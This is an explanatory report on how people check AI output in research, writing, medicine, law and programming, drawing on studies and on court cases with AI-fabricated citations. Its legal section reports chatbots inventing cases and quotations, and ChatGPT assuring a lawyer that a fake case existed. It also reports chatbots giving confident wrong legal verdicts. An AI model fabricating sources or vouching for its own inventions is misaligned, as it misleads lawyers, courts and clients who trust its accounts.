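The case for reading laterally is probably stronger with AI output than with pages written by people. Historians can learn something from how carefully a person has written a page, but a chatbot produces the same tidy headings and confident prose whether its answer is right or wrong.

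### Sixteen researchers and their chatbots

The people in the Stanford experiment knew they were supposed to judge reliability. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed people who had no such instruction. Eleven doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers, in fields from law to health services, each spent half an hour using a chatbot of their choice on a task from their own work. Most used ChatGPT. The participants thought aloud as they worked and learned only afterwards that the study was about verification.

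They usually checked when something clashed with what they already knew. One noticed that the chatbot had merged two items from a list in a paper. Another thought that a summary "doesn't use the language the authors used" and went back to the original. Some were also suspicious of bold statements without a reference.

This way of choosing what to check often misses mistakes about unfamiliar material. People who asked for a summary of a paper they knew checked parts of the summary, but those who asked about an unfamiliar paper often accepted it without checking. They needed to check it more, because they didn't know the paper well enough to notice a mistake. One researcher came across an unfamiliar term and said, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful".

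Six of the 16 said they would check the information later, when they used it in their own writing. This is often sensible under the rule of thumb for when to check, because much of what people read early in a project never gets used. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen. The person may also have forgotten by then that the idea came from a chatbot.

Noticing a mistake didn't always lead to a check either. Six people pointed out inaccuracies but left them uncorrected. One saw that the chatbot had written "GPT-4" where the paper had "GPT-4v", a version that can read images, and decided the difference didn't matter for the task. The same person did ask where the paper's data came from, because that was the purpose of the task.

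A successful check can also make people stop too soon. A researcher who had previously received false quotations from chatbots looked up one of the four quotations in a summary. The chatbot had made it by joining parts of two separate sentences from the same paragraph, but the researcher decided it was correct and didn't check the other three. Even if the quotation had been perfect, the researcher would have learned little about the rest. If each quotation has a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the remaining three is wrong is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

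The checks that worked best were done outside the chatbot. Searching Google Scholar for a title showed whether the publication existed. One researcher couldn't find a suggested reference there or on the page the chatbot had linked to. The study lists this among the strategies that failed because the researcher ended up without a usable source, but it worked as a check because it exposed an invented reference.

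Asking the chatbot for better sources worked less well. The same researcher, exploring a new area with little published work, asked three times and got made-up references in a neat academic format, along with the same two partly relevant links.

Checking whether a real source supported the claim was harder. Three people received sources that looked right from their titles or descriptions but turned out not to fit. One of them said, "I wouldn't know that until I really checked the paper". The usual shortcut was to search the paper for the chatbot's words, which fails if the chatbot has paraphrased. One researcher searched for "mind perception theory", found nothing, dropped the word "theory" and found the passage. Someone who stopped after the first search might have wrongly concluded that the chatbot had invented the idea.

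One researcher discarded a paper because a research tool had wrongly tagged it as a systematic review, a type of paper they didn't want. They should have read the paper instead of relying on the label. This counts as overreliance in this report's opening table, but the researcher lost a good source rather than adding a bad claim.

The study can't provide a catch rate because nobody had an answer key for the participants' own tasks. Thinking aloud also captures only conscious decisions, so it misses the many times a person accepts a sentence without considering whether to check it.

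### What people change in an AI draft

A person revising an AI's draft usually wants to improve the writing and may check its facts only in passing. Some drafts don't need a source. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), for example, 1,501 UK adults each gave their views on three political propositions. An AI turned each view into a paragraph, and the researchers asked the participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

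People didn't need to look anything up, because each person was the best authority on their own opinion. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and mostly in small ways. The median edited paragraph scored 0.96 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. Many of the untouched paragraphs may have been accurate, so the share left unedited isn't a rate of missed errors. But if more than 23% of the paragraphs misstated the person's view, some of those misstatements must have gone uncorrected.

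When people do edit, they seem to respond to how a text reads. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that people revising abstracts, the summaries of scientific papers, changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written ones than in human-written ones, mainly because of textual properties such as readability. People with doctorates were an exception and edited the AI's abstracts more. Frequent AI users edited them no differently from anyone else, so using AI often didn't seem to make people more careful with it.

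Keystroke records show in detail how people revise a text, but they can't show on their own whether the revisions made it more accurate. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) draws on 869 sessions in which people revised either a human-written abstract or an AI-written counterpart. They made 236,033 edits, or about 270 per session. Polishing an opening sentence can take a hundred keystrokes and correcting a wrong date may take only one, so someone with a long log may still have left every factual error in place.

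Professional writers describe the same priorities. *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) collected 36 responses from freelancers who had revised marketing text they drafted with a chatbot. Most of the drafts needed only polishing. A few writers corrected facts such as dates. Two writers, working in Egyptian Arabic and Swahili, reported that the chatbot got local festivities wrong, which local people could recognise without opening a source.

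Having the source in view may not be enough to catch AI errors. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) examines how beginners edited AI drafts of audio description, the narration that tells blind people what a video shows, with the video itself as the evidence. They could fix obvious omissions, but most kept some of the subtler errors. Mistakes about where things were in the picture were especially hard to spot. In one draft, the AI described a circle as surrounding the centre of a neuron when it surrounded the centre of one section. Some editors also added mistakes of their own.

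Editors miss such errors because the wrong version makes sense. An editor who reads that a circle surrounds the centre of a neuron has no reason to question it unless they are comparing every detail with the video. Checking every sentence against the source would catch more of these errors than looking up only what seems odd, but it takes much longer.

### When the source is a drug reference

Medical experiments provide better numbers because researchers can plant an error and log whether anyone opens the page that would expose it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 Australian medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed drugs for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list included one drug that would be dangerous for them. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

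The prescribing software correctly warned the students about dangerous drugs for three patients, and its warnings were switched off for three others. For another three, it missed the dangerous drug and warned against a safe one. The students could open a standard drug reference from inside the program. The researchers said the alerts were "highly accurate" but sometimes wrong, and told the students to always double-check and to trust the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

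With the software off, students prescribed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases. Correct alerts cut this to 8.3%, but it rose to 77.8% when the software was on and gave no alert (omission errors). Students left out the safe drug in 64.3% of cases when a false alert warned against it (commission errors), compared with 7.4% when the software was off.

In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) went back to the logs to see who had opened the reference. They left out three of the nine scenarios, in which the experimenters had interrupted students' reading, so the totals differ slightly from those above. Each row of the table covers 240 cases.

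| Software | Opened the reference for the dangerous drug | Missed the error after opening it | Missed the error without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Correct alert | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Silent about the dangerous drug | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

The software affected which drugs the students looked up, as the first column of figures shows. They looked up the dangerous drug about as often with a correct alert as with no software, but only about a third as often when the software was running but gave no alert. They looked up the safe drug in 48.9% of cases where a false alert flagged it. They seem to have taken the absence of an alert to mean there was no problem, although they knew the software could be wrong.

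Students who opened the reference made far fewer errors. When the software gave no alert, they caught 54.1% of the errors, while students who didn't open the reference caught 17.2%. The percentages for false alerts happened to be the same, with students rejecting 54.1% of them after opening the reference and 17.2% without opening it.

Lyell and colleagues think opening the reference very likely caused the better results. The reference contained the answer, and many students, most of whom rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, had no other way to find it. But the students chose when to look, and as with the chest X-rays, those who were already suspicious were probably more likely to check. The 37-point gap therefore probably overstates how much opening the reference helped.

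The same figures can be used to estimate how much of the harm came from fewer lookups. Suppose students with the silent software had opened the reference as often as they did with the software off (47.1%), and that the extra lookups had worked as well as the real ones. The share of missed errors would have been

0.471 × 0.459 + 0.529 × 0.828 = 0.654

The students actually missed 77.1% in these scenarios, compared with 47.1% when the software was off. Restoring the lookups would have removed about 12 of the 30 extra percentage points, so more than half of the increase would remain even on this generous assumption.

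Part of the rest comes from students who opened nothing. They caught 42.5% of the errors from their own knowledge with the software off, and 17.2% when it was on but silent. The silence may have discouraged them from thinking about the drug at all. But with the software on, this group also included students who were unsure of the drug and would otherwise have looked it up, which would also lower the group's score.

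As in the life-support simulator, some people opened the right information and still missed the error. Nearly half of the students who opened the right page when the software gave no alert still prescribed the drug. Across all the scenarios in which students opened a reference, those who missed the error spent 24.7% of their time reading references, and those who caught it spent 28.4%. That difference is too small to explain much. A student may open a long entry to check the dose and never reach the warning about kidney disease, or may read the warning without connecting it to the patient's test results.

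Experienced doctors would know more of these drugs from memory, so the exact rates probably don't apply to them. A chatbot also gives reasons, which could make a wrong warning more convincing than the software's short, fixed alerts. But a wrong chatbot answer may contain a claim that someone can look up, unlike an alert that never appears.

### When the source is a patient's record

A doctor who reviews an AI-drafted reply to a patient has to compare it with the patient's record, which can be long and may not state the relevant fact in one place. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors caught at most about a third of the planted errors. These doctors knew the subject, so a lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to explain most of the misses.

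The doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements, although omissions were the only type of error that every AI reviewer of the psychology papers missed. A doctor knows roughly what a reply should contain. For example, a patient who mentions chest pain needs to be told when to call an ambulance, and a doctor can notice that this is missing without finding any particular sentence suspicious. Noting what the reply must cover before reading the draft would probably help, for the same reason that it helps the nurse to work out the dose before seeing the AI's figure.

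In ordinary practice, clinicians discard most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals in New York from October 2023 to August 2024 and found a usage rate of 19.4%. This low rate doesn't show that clinicians were vigilant, because the system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply, and people also reject drafts because of their tone or length. Safety depends on how many errors remain in the drafts that clinicians send, which usage records don't measure.

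Checking a draft properly may also take more time than the draft saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones and analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors. They concluded that doctors may spend longer editing the AI's replies than writing their own. If so, a doctor who has already read the record is better off writing the reply from scratch, and one who hasn't read it can't safely approve the draft.

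## Why do lawyers file invented cases when a lookup would expose them?

A lawyer can look up a cited judgment in about a minute, often for free, whereas a doctor may have to search a long record to check an AI-drafted reply. A lawyer who skips the lookup risks a fine and a published opinion that names them. Even so, courts around the world have dealt with more than 2,300 filings containing AI fabrications. Some of the lawyers responsible said they had no idea that an AI could invent a case, so they saw no reason to check. That can't be the whole explanation, because lawyers who knew about the problem have made the same mistake, sometimes while correcting an earlier one.

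### What the count includes

Most figures on the subject come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI had made up, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. The database held 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

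These numbers, like the counts of invented references in research papers, can't give a catch rate. They also leave out any fake that nobody noticed in a filing. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a page by Clio, which sells software to law firms, counts about 955 documented fabrications among roughly 40 million US court cases since January 2023. That is about one in 42,000, but nobody knows how many of the 40 million involved AI. Charlotin told Robert there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

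The decisions are more useful for showing how particular checks failed, because judges often record who looked at what.

### A lookup that found nothing

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, normally worked in New York's state courts, and his firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases. He asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing it, and the chatbot made some up. Judge P. Kevin Castel's order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023) describes what happened next.

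Schwartz did look up one of the cases, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", and gave it to the court even though he couldn't find it. His testimony leaves unclear whether he searched before the first filing or before a later one. He explained the failed search to himself: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get." Like one student in the life-support simulator, he seems to have seen the evidence against the machine's answer and accepted the answer anyway.

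A failed search means little if the database covers few federal cases. But the citation for Varghese gave a volume and page of the Federal Reporter, the standard series of federal appeals decisions, where a different case appears. The text the lawyers later gave the court was also suspicious, because it opens with a claim over the death of George Varghese, then describes an Anish Varghese who was denied boarding on an overbooked flight.

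Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that it was true, but he had read it only for style and had opened none of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, having worked with him for more than 25 years. Avianca's lawyers looked the cases up, and two weeks later they listed seven that they couldn't find. The judge couldn't find several of them either. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

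### Real cases with invented quotations

Checking that the cited cases existed would have caught little in the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), because most of them were real. The plaintiff's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, filed an opening brief with 23 quotations from court decisions, 21 of which were fabricated. For instance, the brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on repeated requests for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial). The *Schimmel* opinion never mentions summary judgment, so anyone who opened it and searched for the phrase would have seen the problem in seconds.

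Mostafavi wrote the first drafts himself, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and ran the results through other AI tools to check for errors. He then filed the briefs without reading them. He told the court that he hadn't known AI could invent legal sources.

The other side apparently missed the fabrications too. The court found them itself and fined Mostafavi $10,000, but refused to make him pay his opponents' legal fees, partly because they had not alerted the court. Robert (2026) reported in *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* that other judges have since criticised lawyers for failing to spot an opponent's fake citations.

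### Past the judge

A Georgia judge refused to reopen Nimat Shahid's divorce in an order that relied on two invented cases. Shahid had argued that her husband hadn't tried hard enough to find her before notifying her by public notice. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, appears to have drafted the order. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes that judges in many state courts rely on lawyers to draft orders.

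Shahid's side pointed out the fake cases on appeal. Lynch's reply did not address the accusation (Akron Legal News, 2025) and cited 11 cases that The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) called "either fake or irrelevant". The appeals court threw out the order and sent the matter back for a new hearing (Watkins, 2025, *Shahid v. Esaam*). It also fined Lynch $2,500. The judges suspected that generative AI had produced the filings, but nobody has confirmed it.

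LoDuca and the Georgia judge both signed text that another lawyer had prepared. Each may have assumed that its author had already checked the citations. Similarly, the newer nurses in the double-checking trial caught fewer errors when they knew a colleague would check too.

### Asking the AI, or trusting the firm

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. It said yes, and that he could find the case on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. He first implied that this answer had misled him. Later he said that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion that the chatbot was unreliable. The answer was not evidence that the case existed, because it came from the system that had invented the case.

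According to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), another lawyer asked Claude to correct fabricated quotations that a law clerk had found in his first draft, then filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotations that were missing from the original decisions or misrepresented them, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

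Some lawyers think their software has already checked the cases. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that her AI tool was connected to Westlaw and checked its own citations. It wasn't, and invented cases appeared across eight filings. Vendors' marketing makes her mistake easier to understand. Charlotin has tracked how legal software companies describe their products and found that most of the main ones overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

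Training and policies don't always help. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the lawyer at fault led his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm also had rules for using AI and had trained over 200 of its staff. Even after learning of an error, some lawyers have corrected the text without going back to the sources. When the lawyer in *Leiske* learned that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false description of the cases. In a New York foreclosure appeal, a brief that admitted "a serious error" cited more fictitious cases, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*.

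Firms' policies may still be useful, since the database would not include any invented cases that they stopped lawyers from filing.

### What the checks cost

The rule of thumb for when to check suggests why a lawyer might skip even a one-minute lookup. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, the AI invents one citation in 100, and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. The chance of at least one invented case is

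1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

Looking up all 20 cases takes 20 minutes and costs $100. If a brief has an 18% chance of containing an invented case and the fine is $10,000, the lookups pay for themselves as long as courts fine at least one in 18 of the lawyers who file a brief with an invented case. But a lawyer who thinks AI can't invent cases puts the chance of an invented case at zero, so even a minute per case seems wasted. Schwartz told the court that he "just never thought it could be made up".

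Misdescribed cases are harder to catch because the lawyer has to read the judgments. If reading one takes half an hour, reading all 20 takes ten hours and costs $3,000. At the same error rate, the expected fine would be only about $1,800 even if courts caught every bad brief, so fines alone give a lawyer little reason to read everything. The better reasons are the lawyer's duty to the court and the harm a bad argument can do to a client. Searching an opinion for a quotation is much quicker, and would have exposed most of the inventions in Mostafavi's brief.

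Even a careful reading of the cited case won't reveal every mistake. Hicks, writing for the non-profit Free Law Project, points out that a later court may have overturned the decision. To find that out, a lawyer needs a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case. Hicks also describes recent tests by the legal AI company Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up, a mistake that only someone who knows the client's case is likely to notice.

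Errors that are harder to catch may make up a growing share of the total. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law.

### How often the tools are wrong

Specialised legal research tools look up real documents before they answer, so invented material should be rarer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers tested several leading tools and found they still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The tests, published in a journal in 2025, covered older versions of the tools, so those rates are a poor guide to current products.

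*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, early 2026) tested three general chatbots on 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score out of ten. The last column counts wrong verdicts given a confidence score of nine or ten.

| | Right | Wrong | Wrong but confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 |
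| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 |

Meta AI was highly confident every time it was wrong, so a student who checked only its hesitant answers would have caught none of its mistakes. All three chatbots did worst on problems involving a 2018 change in the law. They had been instructed to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have raised their confidence.

### Students who know the penalties

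John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. While 81.6% knew that submitting an invented case could put them in contempt of court, 71.1% had no formal training in the ethical use of AI. Just over half (52.6%) said they only "sometimes" cross-check the AI's output. Even if that half included everyone who didn't know about the penalty, at least a third of all the students knew about it and still checked only sometimes.

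Students who had met fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at an average of 4.2 out of 5, versus 2.8 for those who had never met one. John and colleagues suggest that being fooled, or nearly fooled, teaches people to check. But it is just as plausible that students who check more discover more fakes, since a student who never looks anything up could use dozens of invented cases and honestly report having seen none. Each student answered the survey only once, so the results can't show which explanation is right. The students were also volunteers describing their own habits.

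### Have sanctions changed anything?

The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news coverage, training courses and warnings from judges. The quarterly number of cases has fallen since then. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

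Delays in finding cases may explain some of that. Excluding this year's 1,390 cases, the database now has 944 from earlier years, but it had only 712 in late December 2025. Charlotin has apparently added more than 200 older cases since then, and he will probably find more from recent months too.

Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If models invent fewer cases, courts will see fewer even if lawyers check no more than before. Closer scrutiny could raise the count even while lawyers' habits improve, because more fakes come to light when judges press opposing lawyers to report them.

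Penalties have also been uneven. Langham (2026) counts monetary sanctions in 97 of 524 US cases in 2025 (19%) and in 58 of 668 in 2026 up to late July (9%), though some of the newer cases may still have been awaiting a penalty. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to take care, over the objection of a judge who wanted sanctions.

Some courts now require filers to certify their citations. Florida requires them to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library. Making such a specific promise may prompt a lawyer to check the citations, but LoDuca had already sworn that his filing was true without opening any of the cases it cited. To test such a rule properly, researchers would need to check the citations in random samples of filings from before and after the rule, in courts that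 adopted it and courts that didn't. Charlotin's counts can't replace this test because they depend on what judges notice and choose to write about.

Another proposal would require anyone who cites an unpublished case to attach a copy. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) attributes the idea to Shay Elbaum. The rule would at least force somebody to look for the document. In *Mata*, though, the judge demanded copies of the missing decisions, and the lawyers gave him text that ChatGPT had written.

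## Does reading, running or testing code catch its bugs?

Running AI-written code exposes crashes and obviously wrong answers, but many bugs appear only with particular inputs. To catch those, someone has to think of the inputs or spot the problem by reading the code. In small experiments, people judged AI-written code more accurately when they decided on some test cases first, and perhaps also when they could see the program's values as it ran. None of these experiments compared reading, running and testing on the same bugs.

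### One bug, five checks

Suppose a tennis club asks an AI for a function that compares two court bookings and returns True if they overlap. Times are whole hours on the 24-hour clock, and the club lets one booking start at the moment another ends. The AI writes:

```python
def overlaps(start1, end1, start2, end2):
    return start1 <= end2 and start2 <= end1
```

Both `<=` signs ("at or before") should be `<` ("before"). As written, the function treats bookings for 9–10 and 10–11 as overlapping, so the club's website turns away the second player even though the court is free.

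The programmer could run the function once or write unit tests for it. A unit test is a short piece of code that calls a function with a chosen input and fails if the result differs from an answer the programmer wrote down beforehand. A boundary test uses an input at the point where the right answer changes.

| Check | Bookings | Right answer | Function returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running it once | 9–11 and 10–12 | True | True |
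| Ordinary test | 9–10 and 14–15 | False | False |
| Boundary test | 9–10 and 10–11 | False | True |

Only the boundary test exposes the bug. After the first two checks, the programmer has seen one correct True and one correct False, which can feel like enough for a function with only two possible answers.

A reader can find the bug without running the code, but the line looks sensible. The reader has to stop at the equals sign in `<=`, ask what happens when the two times are the same, and know the club's rule. If the club needed a gap between players to sweep the court, `<=` would be right and reporting it as a bug would be a false alarm.

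The fifth check compares the function with a slower version that is easier to get right:

```python
def overlaps_slowly(start1, end1, start2, end2):
    hours1 = set(range(start1, end1))
    hours2 = set(range(start2, end2))
    return len(hours1 & hours2) > 0
```

This version lists the hours that each booking uses and looks for an hour on both lists. A 9–10 booking uses only the hour that starts at 9. The 36 possible bookings between 9:00 and 17:00 make 1,296 pairs, and a computer can try them all in an instant. The two functions disagree on 168 pairs. In all of them, one booking ends as the other begins, a case the programmer didn't need to think of in advance.

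Trying a few random bookings would be less reliable. The 168 pairs that expose the bug are 13% of the total, but if bookings could start and end at any minute, only about one pair in 360 would. Real players book back-to-back slots all the time, so they would find the bug within days.

The slow version can also be wrong. A programmer who thinks that a 9–10 booking uses both hour 9 and hour 10 will build the same mistake into it, and the two functions will agree.

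### What programmers say they do

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts from researchers who write code, nearly all at US universities. In summer 2025, each described one recent task they had used AI for and how they decided whether the result was acceptable. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them professional developers, about their usual methods.

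| Method | O'Brien and colleagues | Latif and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% | 73.3% |
| Reading it or tracing its logic | 19.4% | 66.4% |
| Unit tests | 2.8% | 26.7% |
| Review by another person | 2.0% | 20.7% |

The professionals may well check more, but the surveys also asked different questions. O'Brien and colleagues asked people to describe a single task in their own words, while Latif and colleagues let them select every method they use. O'Brien and colleagues counted "I tested it" as running the code unless the person clearly meant a set of tests, so the 2.8% figure may be slightly low. Still, 28.7% of the researchers they surveyed said they regularly use unit tests when programming, so many who know how to write tests apparently didn't write any for the AI's code, or didn't think them worth mentioning.

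Some researchers (7.5%) compared the output with a result they already had, which is close to the slow-version check. Researchers who mentioned reading the code weren't reliably more confident in their evaluation than those who didn't. Their confidence was more closely related to how much they trusted the AI and their own ability to do the task.

In Latif and colleagues' survey, 25.0% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of code before running it. Another 44.8% said they read the code but expect to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skim it or run it straight away. People who reported reading more carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often. The rank correlation was −0.53, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly opposite.

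These data are self-reported, so they leave out bugs that nobody had found, and each respondent supplied both of the measures being correlated. Latif and colleagues warn that the correlation could reflect general conscientiousness. Experience may also contribute, because about half of those with eight or more years of programming said they read every line, compared with roughly one in eight or fewer of those with less experience.

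All but one of the 116 respondents (99.1%) had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug, so almost nobody's checks, including those of the careful readers, had caught everything. The figure doesn't measure what share of bugs the checks caught, because someone who accepted one bad change counts the same as someone who accepted hundreds.

Latif and colleagues also watched another 14 developers build a small web application with their own AI tools. One developer noticed the AI's reasoning going wrong and stopped it, but couldn't find a small bug in the finished code. Another admitted to accepting code he doubted because he had already paid for it and didn't want to waste the money, which is a poor reason to skip a check because the money is spent either way.

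Participants and survey respondents described bugs that remained in programs that had worked when demonstrated. In one program, the code that stored data and the code that displayed it had come to rely on conflicting assumptions. In another, a fix had silently disabled the checks on user input, which a programmer who entered only sensible values would never notice. One respondent, who wrote that "the confident tone did the reviewing for me", had merged a change after only skimming it because the AI's summary listed the edge cases it supposedly handled.

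### Watching the values as the code runs

In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues tested whether people judge code better when they can see what it is doing. Eight people used an editor that showed each variable's value beside the code and updated it after every edit. Nine others had to press a button to run the code, and had to add print statements to see intermediate values. Most of the 17 were students.

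In one task, everyone saw five AI suggestions, all wrong, for finding the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a string. If two pairs were equally common, the program had to choose the one that came first alphabetically. All eight people with the live display judged the code correctly, while three of the nine without it submitted a solution that broke the rule about ties.

In a second task, two of the five suggestions were right. Again, everyone with the live display reached a correct judgement, but three people without it ran out of time before they finished checking. Ferdowsi and colleagues call this underreliance. These people failed to benefit from correct code, but this isn't quite a false alarm because they hadn't rejected it.

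The result is encouraging but far from conclusive. With so few participants, a gap this large in either task would arise by chance about one time in five (p = 0.206). The six failures came from five people, because one person failed both tasks.

Three people missed the tie bug. One never ran the code. The other two ran one suggestion on the example they had been given, which contained a boundary case, a tie. They hadn't first worked out the right answer, so the wrong output looked fine to them. One of these two also trusted an incorrect comment in the code that ties were settled alphabetically.

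The live display probably helped by making each check easier, which fits the rule of thumb for when to check. One person without it added a print statement to every suggestion, reran them all, and then forgot which ones had looked promising. People with the display judged the code at least as well, even though in the second task they spent a median of 14% of their time in the panel where they could read the suggestions, compared with 30% for the others.

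### Settling the tests before seeing the code

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues had 15 programmers judge code from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already old by then. Each task came with five suggestions, one correct and four with bugs the model itself had made. The programmers had to pick the correct suggestion or say there wasn't one. They could run the code and write their own tests.

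Each programmer did three tasks, each under a different condition. In one, they saw all five suggestions straight away. In another, they first saw two tests written by the AI and said whether each gave the right answer. In the third, they saw only the inputs for the two tests and supplied the answers themselves. The software then removed any suggestion that conflicted with their responses.

| Before seeing the code | Correct judgements | Average time |
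|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 328 seconds |
| Judged two AI-written tests | 84% | 284 seconds |
| Supplied the answers to two tests | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant. Some of that rise came from having fewer suggestions left to check, usually three or four. But someone choosing at random would go from 20% to at most 33%, so better odds of guessing correctly explain little of the improvement. The study can't show whether people became better at finding bugs or had fewer bugs to find. The score also counts picking a buggy program and rejecting the correct one as the same mistake, so it doesn't separate missed bugs from false alarms.

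A test helps only if it exposes the bug. In one task, three people who saw no AI-written tests failed to find the correct program. One hadn't run any of the code. The other two had written their own tests, but none of those tests revealed what was wrong.

Supplying the right answers was sometimes difficult. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0, and everyone who saw a test with that answer agreed with it. But half of those who had to supply the answer said 3. Because of this mistake, the software deleted every program that returned 0, including the correct one.

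The AI's answer happened to be right here, so this result may not count against working out your own answer first. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might have accepted a 3 if the AI had suggested it. In another task, both of the AI's tests had wrong answers, and everyone asked to judge them rejected them. One of those tests treated "Hello_world" as acceptable when the instructions allowed only lowercase letters, which is easy to see once someone points to the example.

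### Where reviewers look

Reviewers seem to spend more time on code they believe an AI wrote, but nobody has shown that they find more bugs in it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written the original code before AI coding tools became common. The researchers planted faults in it and labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

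Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex passages. Khojah and colleagues take shorter eye jumps as a sign of closer reading, but the jumps stayed about the same length, so by that measure participants didn't read the code more thoroughly. The researchers didn't record how many planted faults participants found, so the study doesn't show what share they caught or whether the extra time was useful.

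Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. But they may have looked longer because they had noticed a bug, as with the students in the life-support simulator.

Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt printed above the labelled code, either as background or as a requirement to check the code against. This is sensible, because code can be judged only against what it is supposed to do. It would help the tennis club, though, only if the prompt mentioned back-to-back bookings.

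### Security holes

Running a program is a particularly weak way to check its security, because no honest user would type the dangerous inputs. Suppose a website shows customers their invoices by opening whichever file name appears in the web address. This works every time the programmer tries it, but an attacker can replace the file name with a path to the site's password file, a trick known as path traversal.

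Perry and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early study of AI and insecure code. According to *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), it found that developers with AI assistants were more likely to write insecure code and more confident that it was secure. Those assistants mostly suggested code for a person to use, whereas current coding agents edit files and run commands themselves.

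Baumann and colleagues studied these agents in use by collecting almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. They ran an automatic scanner called Semgrep on the code before and after each commit (a saved change to a project).

| Who wrote the committed code | New security warnings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| People only | 0.12 |
| People and the agent | 0.15 |
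| The agent, at least 99% of it | 0.47 |

The scanner gave about one warning per 2,100 lines of agent-written code and one per 8,300 lines of human-written code. It matches known patterns, so some warnings will be harmless and it will miss some real vulnerabilities. People may also give agents different kinds of work than they do themselves. The scanner only saw problems that remained after any checking, so the gap could come from agents making more mistakes, people checking less, or both.

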